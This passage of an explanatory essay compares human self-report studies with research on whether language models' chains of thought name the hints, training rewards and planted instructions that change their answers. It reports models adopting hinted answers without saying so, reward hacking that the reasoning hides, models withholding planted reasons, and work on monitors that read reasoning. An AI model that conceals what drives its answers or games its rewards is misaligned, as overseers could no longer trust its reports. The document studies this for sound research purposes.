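Yet the task made it unusually easy for people to know what drove their choices. A table listed the attributes, so nobody had to work out what might matter. The experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. They also excluded anyone who picked the left or the right option more than 80 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it meant the study could not have found strong versions of the position effect that the stocking shoppers missed. The correlations show that people know how they weigh the considerations in front of them, but not whether they would notice a cause that was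 missing from the table.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted accuracy. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) applies the same comparison of weights to language models.

A thesis by Farber (2026) found much less agreement between people's stated reasons and their choices when the choices were about food. Asked which of nine attributes mattered most to them, only 12.9 per cent of 471 people named the one their choices suggested, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random answers. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that estimating one person's weights well requires a large number of choices. Some of Farber's participants may have been right about themselves while the estimate was wrong.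 The result therefore isn't strong evidence that people understand their eating badly, but the comparison is worth repeating with more choices per person.

### When is a stated cause credible?

A person's report of what caused her behaviour is usually more believable if she gives it soon afterwards, because she may still remember what she noticed. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget the real influences and rely on general beliefs instead. But reporting early doesn't help if the person never noticed the influence, as with the stocking shoppers, who answered as soon as they had chosen.

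People are more likely to give the real cause of their behaviour when it was noticeable and seemed like the sort of thing that would have such an effect. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to miss the order in which they see things, the tone of a voice, and the absence of something, such as friendly remarks an acquaintance never makes. They also expected people to overlook small causes of large effects. Insomniacs in one study, for example, blamed stress or neurosis and overlooked an overheated room.

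They thought Greenspoon's subjects had an easy task by this standard, since the "mmm-hmm" was almost the only thing that happened and was an obvious reason to say more of something. They were right that the sound was noticeable, but the plural ending was not, and Dulany's subjects connected the sound with the wrong feature of their words.

A stated reason is less credible when another plausible cause was present. In a 1931 experiment by Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even when he pressed them. Before giving it, he had shown some participants a weight twirling on a cord, which did not help. All of these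 participants credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

The experimenter had told Anna to choose by colour, so she would probably have said "colour" whether or not it influenced her choice. Her answer is therefore very weak evidence that it did. A stated reason is better evidence when the person would have been unlikely to give it if it were false. Someone rating nine features of a home has no such ready-made answer, so if her ratings match her choices, that is stronger evidence that she knows what influenced them.

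Finally, the question can suggest the answer. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter apologised and asked about it, 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating. Asking about a plausible cause encourages people to agree, and asking about an implausible one, like the position of some stockings, encourages them to deny it. Ericsson and Simon preferred answers containing details that were not in the question. "Yes, I used subgoals" is weak evidence that someone solved a problem in stages. If they describe a particular stage that fits the rest of what they did, it is much harder to see how they could have given that answer without remembering the stage.

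The experimenter could therefore ask Anna, straight after the last pair, what she had looked at on those two cards. He would then ask her to rate how much the colour, dot, side and size of the card had influenced her choices over the whole session. He could compare her ratings with weights estimated from her hundred choices, and with the ratings of someone who had watched her choose.

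## Do language models mention the cues that change their answers?

Experimenters can run much the same test on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often looks like someone working through a problem on paper, so readers may take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it names the factors that produced the answer. They use the same term for explanations that a model gives after its answer.

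Miles Turpin and colleagues reported an early experiment with hidden cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Some prompts attributed one of the answers to an expert. In others, the correct answers to the worked examples followed a pattern of positions. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. The pattern of positions resembles the position effect that the stocking shoppers missed.

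### Counting the mentions

In the usual design, the experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the experimenter checks whether the explanation mentions the professor. If it doesn't change, there is no influence to report, so the experimenter sets that question aside. The faithfulness rate is then:

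faithfulness rate = changes to the hinted answer that the explanation links to the hint / all changes to the hinted answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, it switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them, and 60 of its explanations for those 200 answers mention the hint. The rate of mention is 60/200, or 30 per cent.

Some of the 200 answers may have changed by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The experimenter can estimate how many from the answers that moved to the two options that were neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. If 40 answers moved to those options, about 20 to each, then about 20 of the 200 would probably have moved to the hinted option without the hint. Explanations for those 20 should not be expected to mention the hint, because it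 did not change the answers. Excluding them gives a rate of 60/180, or 33 per cent. For a less stable model, with 160 answers moving to the other two options, the same calculation excludes 80 answers and gives 50 per cent.

This correction assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. They won't be if the hint points to the correct answer, since a model that was wrong the first time may simply get it right the second time. *CRoS* (2026) mostly avoids this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hinting at a wrong answer. The model is unlikely to produce that particular answer by guessing.

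### How often do models mention the hint?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude's chains of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek's did in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

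Young adapted the six types of hint for 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, and gave each model 498 questions. The table leaves out one type, which only moved the hinted answer to position A and rarely changed the model's answer.

| What the hint claimed about an answer | Answers changed | Hint given as a basis for the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
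| A Stanford professor believed it was correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint.

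The choice of test made a large difference even within Young's data. The figures above come from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as one about what the professor believed, and left only the remaining cases to a panel of models. On the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9 per cent and the second 97.3 per cent for the same answers. Many explanations apparently referred to the professor without treating his opinion as a reason. Similarly, Anna might mention that some cards had dots but deny that the dots influenced her, saying she went by colour.

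Young does not correct for answers that changed by chance, but the effect can be roughly estimated from the hint that only moved an answer to position A, which was followed by 186 changes to the hinted answer. If about that many changes would follow any ineffective hint, the rate for the supposed earlier conversation rises from 35.5 to about 50 per cent, while the rate for the stolen answer key rises only from 79.4 to 84 per cent. The rate for the earlier conversation, the lowest in the table, is therefore the least certain.

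These hints all favoured wrong answers, and models may be less likely to mention hints that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A helpful hint makes it easier to write a sound argument for the answer, and that argument can hide the hint's influence.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

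Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful, because a short text cannot list everything that affected an answer. They tested three small models with three types of hint, and at least 80 per cent of the explanations they checked left the hint out. They then generated many explanations for each question and estimated the probability that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. For one model given a professor's hint, that probability was nearly 90 per cent in batches of 16.

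This supports their view less than it seems to. If each explanation had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in a set of 16 would mention it about 89 per cent of the time, but a user who read only one explanation would see no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time. For the other two types of hint, generating more explanations made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning text without being mentioned there. They took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with an ellipsis. In many of their tests, more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the reasoning in those cases was helping to produce the answer. This resembles the possibility that dotted cards had come to look warmer to Anna.

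### When training rewards the cue

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the learning experiments. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model can sometimes score highly by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Young reports that when training increased the models' use of hints in this way, their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that the models had not been trained against a monitor, a system that reads the reasoning to catch bad behaviour.

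In the first test, nobody rewarded the models for following hints, so the closest human parallel is a single choice between stockings. In the second, the researchers repeatedly rewarded one kind of response, and the models gave it more often. They then checked whether the models' explanations mentioned what the models were using. Thorndike did the same with marked cards, and Greenspoon with plural nouns.

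Reinforcement learning also works much as Thorndike thought human learning did. Being told "right" may give a person information, but a training program uses the score to adjust the model directly, and the score need not appear in any text the model reads. A model's reasoning may still contain a guess about how the scoring works, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores. So even though the reinforcement is automatic, the model's explanation may include the rule.

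Other training methods can make models mention the cue more often in their explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports an arithmetic experiment in which 75 per cent of the training hints were correct, so a model could get most answers right just by copying them. Four modified training methods made models mention the hint in their reasoning substantially more often than standard reinforcement learning did.

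Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning has less effect when it does not specifically reward hint-following. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested OLMo-3 at successive stages of its development. After the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model followed 10 per cent of hints, down from 15 per cent. Of the hints it followed, the share it did not acknowledge, corrected for chance, went from 57 to 51 per cent, which was not a significant change. The comparison with Chen and colleagues' result is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks.

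### How Claude added 36 and 59

An explanation can also describe steps that did not produce the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and Claude correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

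The researchers traced the computation with a replacement model, an approximate copy whose parts are easier to interpret. They found two pathways working in parallel. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers describe no step in which Claude carried a 1.

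According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because Claude learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to do the calculation separately. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders applies here too, since someone who knew nothing about Claude's workings would probably also have guessed that it carried the 1. The answer was partly right, since Claude did use the last digits.

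An experiment that changed part of the computation supports the trace. The part that handled numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if these parts determine the last digit. But the tracing method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and their published examples are successes. The addition case therefore shows that such mismatches happen, but it doesn't show how common they are.

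Other models may also have their own ways of adding. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represented numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating the helix.

### Hints that take work to use

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model's reasoning text is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. If a model can settle on an answer before it writes, as Claude could when adding two small numbers, the text may only justify that answer, but if it needs the text to work out the answer, the necessary steps have to appear there in some form.

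Dhoot and colleagues describe an experiment in which Emmons and colleagues gave Google's Gemini models two kinds of hint. A simple hint stated a wrong answer, while a complex one gave a calculation that identified it. The models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. The complex hint only slightly increased how often they chose the wrong answer, and when they followed it, they often wrote out the calculation. *Unspoken Hints* similarly reports that models often mentioned hints in the form of equations but often adopted plain answers without saying so.

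In August 2025, the research organisation METR tested the argument more carefully in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. Its researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and attached them to hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They used only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer was good evidence that it had used the clue. Models often ignored the clues, so the researchers also had to use an unnatural prompt to encourage the models to use them.

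In 21,272 of these runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. But an explanation could pass this test by doing either. METR gives the example of a model that claims it saw the sum in a dream and then works it out correctly. The explanation passes because it shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. When METR required the explanation to mention the clue, models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues.

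A reader may still be able to detect an influence that the explanation leaves out. METR gave another model the problems and the reasoning but not the clues, and it correctly flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs in which a clue had been used. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the runs in which no clue had been used. If only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the runs it flagged would be false positives.

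Dhoot and colleagues repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the highest. For complex hints, GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points and most models were close to zero. The highest figure for complex hints was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, which was given a different kind of complex hint from the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 followed complex hints fairly often but almost always showed that it was doing so.

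These results support Emmons and colleagues, but the standard for explanations differed between the two kinds of hint. With a simple hint, the explanation had to refer to the supplied answer or openly rely on it, whereas with a complex hint it only had to carry out the calculation. A model could therefore meet the second standard without saying why it was doing odd arithmetic in a science question. This easier standard may account for some of the improvement.

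The models also wrote out calculations when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well each model could work out the hints with and without written reasoning. Writing improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy at multiplying large numbers by at most 12 points, while most of the other models depended on it heavily. Yet for every pairing of model and calculation, even those where writing made little difference, models followed no more than 30 per cent of hints without showing the work. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit. If so, different training could remove the habit, and a more capable model's reasoning may show no trace of a calculation that another model has to write out.

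### What experimenters can do with a model

Unlike a person, who would remember the question, a model can start each run afresh, so experimenters can ask it the same question many times with and without a hint. If it chooses C in 2 of 100 runs without the hint and 62 of 100 with it, the hint accounts for about 60 of those 62 choices. Comparing runs of the same model in this way answers much of Smith and Miller's objection about causes that show only across groups.

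Researchers can also use reruns to test explanations without planting a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind on models' ordinary behaviour. It also describes a 2026 study that looked for contradictions instead, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Models' reasoning can therefore be unfaithful even when nobody tries to mislead them.

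Researchers can also inspect a model's internal states, as they did for the addition problem, but this does not yet guarantee a better explanation. In tests on Qwen3-8B, *Would this change your answer?* found that none of its tools for interpreting those states improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

A person usually explains a choice after making it, unless the experimenter asks for the rule first, as Verplanck and Hislop did. A model can give one account in its chain of thought, before it answers, and another in the answer or afterwards, and the two often differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, and used keywords to detect mentions of the hint. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, in both in 32.4 per cent and in neither in 11.8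 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may not have helped produce that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can test whether the reasoning matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting text into models' reasoning reliably changed the output, but the models seldom mentioned the inserted text when they explained themselves. They mentioned it more often when it was plausible, and almost never when it was extreme and obviously responsible for the change.

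## When a model omits the cue, is it unable to report it or withholding it?

When a model adopts a hinted answer and gives other reasons for it, we can ask the question psychologists asked about Greenspoon's subjects, which is whether they were unaware of the cause or concealing it. Asking this about a model need not assume consciousness. Either information about the cue's influence does not reach the process that writes the explanation, or it does and the explanation omits it. The second case is withholding, but it needs no motive, since training that discourages certain kinds of text could produce it.

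Whether the model has the information depends partly on where the cause is. The model can still read a hint in the prompt when it explains itself, just as Levy's informed subjects had been told the rule. But the prompt doesn't show that the hint changed the answer. Other causes aren't in the text and may lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads and writes.

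### Asking a model why

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models often mentioned a hint in their chain of thought but left it out of their answers, so the hint itself was available to report. The omission is weak evidence of withholding, because answers normally leave out most of the reasoning and nobody had asked the models what influenced them.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* describes an experiment in which researchers asked models directly about their answers. They gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, here Einstein. The researchers planted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had exploited his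 name). They let the model continue from there, then asked why its list didn't mention Einstein. Another language model counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the first model's own.

| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the reason |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
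| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models often gave substitute reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

These rates would mean little if the models could no longer read the planted sentence. Chat software often removes a model's earlier reasoning before the next question, leaving the model to guess. Here the reasoning seems to have remained available, because one reply described what its hidden reasoning had contained, and Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 71 per cent of the time. Some of those reasons are easy to guess, such as the link between Coca-Cola and sugar, but guessing would probably not succeed that often. If Qwen3-235B could usually read the plausible reason, it could presumably read the extreme one too, yet it disclosed the extreme one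 only 18 per cent of the time. This difference is good evidence that it was leaving out information it had.

The strict definition of disclosure may explain part of the difference. A model that described the hateful sentence as a stray instruction, rather than as its own reason, would not have counted as disclosing it. The rates may also be too low because they may include lists that still contained the item. The researchers say they asked the question when the item was missing, but they also report asking it after all 30,000 lists. If so, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63 per cent of the lists that had changed, but its rate for extreme reasons would rise only to 7 per cent, so the contrast remains.

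The source of the instruction also mattered. When the researchers put the same kind of instruction in the user's message in a small case study, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. A model can therefore name an instruction as the cause of its behaviour, at least when the instruction comes from someone else.

The researchers also checked Qwen3-8B's activations for signs of deception while it wrote its explanations, and found patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. But the correlations they report, up to 0.56 for flattery and 0.41 for dishonesty, are the highest for any item, and they were almost the same for extreme and plausible reasons. The patterns would be evidence of concealment only if they were weaker when the model gives an honest explanation.

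### Can models describe what training has taught them?

If reward changed Anna's choices, it did so by changing a tendency, not through a planted sentence she could reread. The closest equivalent in a model is a tendency that training put into its weights.

*Self-Interpretability* describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to be risk-seeking or risk-averse. The examples showed risky or cautious behaviour without describing it, but the models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds that models do this unreliably unless researchers train them to.

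Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each character's options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

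The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them, much as Morris and colleagues did for people. The estimates closely matched the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between reported weights and those used by the fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
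|---|---:|---:|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports from the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after practice at describing other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and a model could not work out his taste from what people usually like. The original models' reports confirm this. The fine-tuned models also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

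Practice also helped with preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. For 100 new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These are close to what Morris and colleagues found for people.

The models had clearly acquired information they could report, but they may not have got it by examining how they chose. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the models to use the weights could have taught them to describe the weights as a side effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same objection, that a model may be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences rather than monitoring a decision. The fact may even be about Macbeth rather than the model, and a reader could also learn it from Macbeth's choices.

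*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) makes this more likely. It reports that one common kind of fine-tuning acts like the same push on the model's activations whatever the model is doing. A push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and call itself a risk-taker. The description would be right even though the model had not consulted its choices to produce it.

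The same source reports that these effects weaken when the behaviour depends on a trigger. A hidden cue is such a trigger, since Anna's tendency applies only to cards with dots. A model may therefore be able to report that it likes risk yet fail to report that it likes whichever answer a professor has endorsed.

### Could an outsider give the same report?

Nisbett and Wilson argued that a correct explanation of one's own behaviour shows no special self-knowledge if an observer would have given the same explanation. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what influences choices, so they should be good at guessing such explanations.

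*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes how a model can sometimes seem to report its own temperature correctly, temperature being a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a factual one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

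Any claim of special access needs this second model as a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reruns show a hint changed 60 of a model's 100 answers. The model then labels each answer as changed or unchanged by the hint, and 80 of the 100 labels are correct. If an outside model given the same questions, hints and answers also labels 80 correctly, the first model may have only inferred that hints matter most on hard questions. If the outside model labels only 65 correctly, the first model probably has information that the outside model lacks, provided that both have had the same practice at the task.

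*Looking Inward* (2024) used a control of this kind. It trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and they predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could make these predictions by working out its response and then describing it. This self-knowledge is limited, because it lets the model predict what it will do but not explain why. Similarly, Anna could predict which of two cards she would choose by imagining them, and still think she was going by colour.

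Other comparisons have been less favourable to the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of grammar judgements by Song and colleagues, in which a model's stated judgements matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) says that the apparent advantage of self-reports came largely from similarity between models. The observer should therefore be as similar to the first model as possible, since a very different observer may do worse only because it processes language differently.

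Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guesses from general knowledge, but not the possibility that an outsider trained on the same choices could describe a model's weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned nearly the same weights from the same choices, so each could probably have described the other's. They would show special access only if, where their weights differed, each model's report followed its own weights rather than the other's.

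For someone who only wants to know why a model gave an answer, an inferred report can be as useful as one based on special access, as long as it is true. The difference matters when the cause is unusual, because inference works well for causes an outsider would expect, and a hidden cue is designed to be unexpected.

### Which internal states can a model report?

Experimenters can test access more directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represents dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

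With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of Anthropic's publicly available models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before it wrote the word, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. Injecting the patterns also did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

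The failures are just as relevant to hidden cues. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the reply even though the model denied detecting it. Lindsey notes that something else, such as an impulse to refuse, could have masked a successful detection, so this case does not establish that the information was unavailable to the model.

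Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He inserted an odd word, "bread", as the model's own reply, and the model said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The model therefore used its earlier internal state to judge whether the reply was its own, but a researcher could change that state and make the model falsely claim that it had intended the reply.

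Models may detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on large open models. The models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model with only this ability might report that something odd had affected its answer, but it could only guess that the cause was the professor.

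In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers tried to identify which internal representations a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their method finds a pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to say that word later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

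They also split fuller representations of concepts into the part made up of these patterns and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, whereas swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent. Most of a concept's representation therefore has little direct effect on the model's answers about it.

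A model can also use information that is not in this reportable part. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so something inside it was tracking their length. But the patterns for numbers were inactive until the researchers asked how long a line was, and the model then answered correctly. Information may therefore be missing from the reportable part until the model is asked about it, so whether a model is able to report something depends partly on the question.

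The researchers could also make the model's report disagree with its behaviour. They gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This is clearer evidence than Verplanck got with his cards that a report can disagree with the behaviour it describes, though the researchers had to interfere with the model to get it.

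This method could help show whether a model is unable to report a cue or is withholding it. If the pattern for a cue is active while the model writes an explanation that omits it, the information was probably available to the model. Similarly, the researchers found active patterns for "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. But an active pattern for "professor" might mean only that the model had read the word, not that it had represented the professor's opinion as the reason for its answer. An inactive pattern is also inconclusive, because the method covers only words that are single units in the model's vocabulary.

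### What does training a model to confess change?

If models have the information and leave it out, rewarding them for disclosure should help. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried this in 2025 by training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. OpenAI rewarded honesty in the confession regardless of how well the model had done the task, so a model could admit to a shortcut and keep the reward it had earned by taking it. This resembles paying human subjects for a correct report.

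The models confessed to nearly all of the misbehaviour that the confessions were meant to reveal. Training may have given them better access to what they had done, made them more willing to disclose it, or merely taught them what a confession looks like. If a model misbehaved in 10 of 100 answers and confessed after every one, it would confess to all 10 but also confess falsely 90 times. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a model confesses falsely. They also need to vary the cue at random and check whether the model names the one it used.

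*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers clearer evidence about willingness. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also became more likely to admit to hidden objectives. The objectives were in the instructions at the start of the conversation, along with an order not to reveal them, so the models already had the information. The researchers say their method makes a model more likely to confess an objective it can already put into words, and that the results may not apply to objectives acquired in training.

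The practice that Plunkett and colleagues gave their models is different because nobody had told those models to hide their weights, so greater willingness to report them probably doesn't explain the improvement. The models may have gained better access to the weights, or just learned to use the −100 to 100 scale properly. Researchers could help separate these explanations by checking whether practice also improved the order in which a model ranked the five attributes for each character, since better use of the scale alone would leave that order unchanged.

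Training a model's explanations can also change the behaviour they explain. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training the honest reporting into an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main task. With other methods, researchers should repeat the original test after the training, with and without the hint. If the hint now changes fewer answers, the model has less influence from the hint to report, which may account for some of the apparent gain in honesty.
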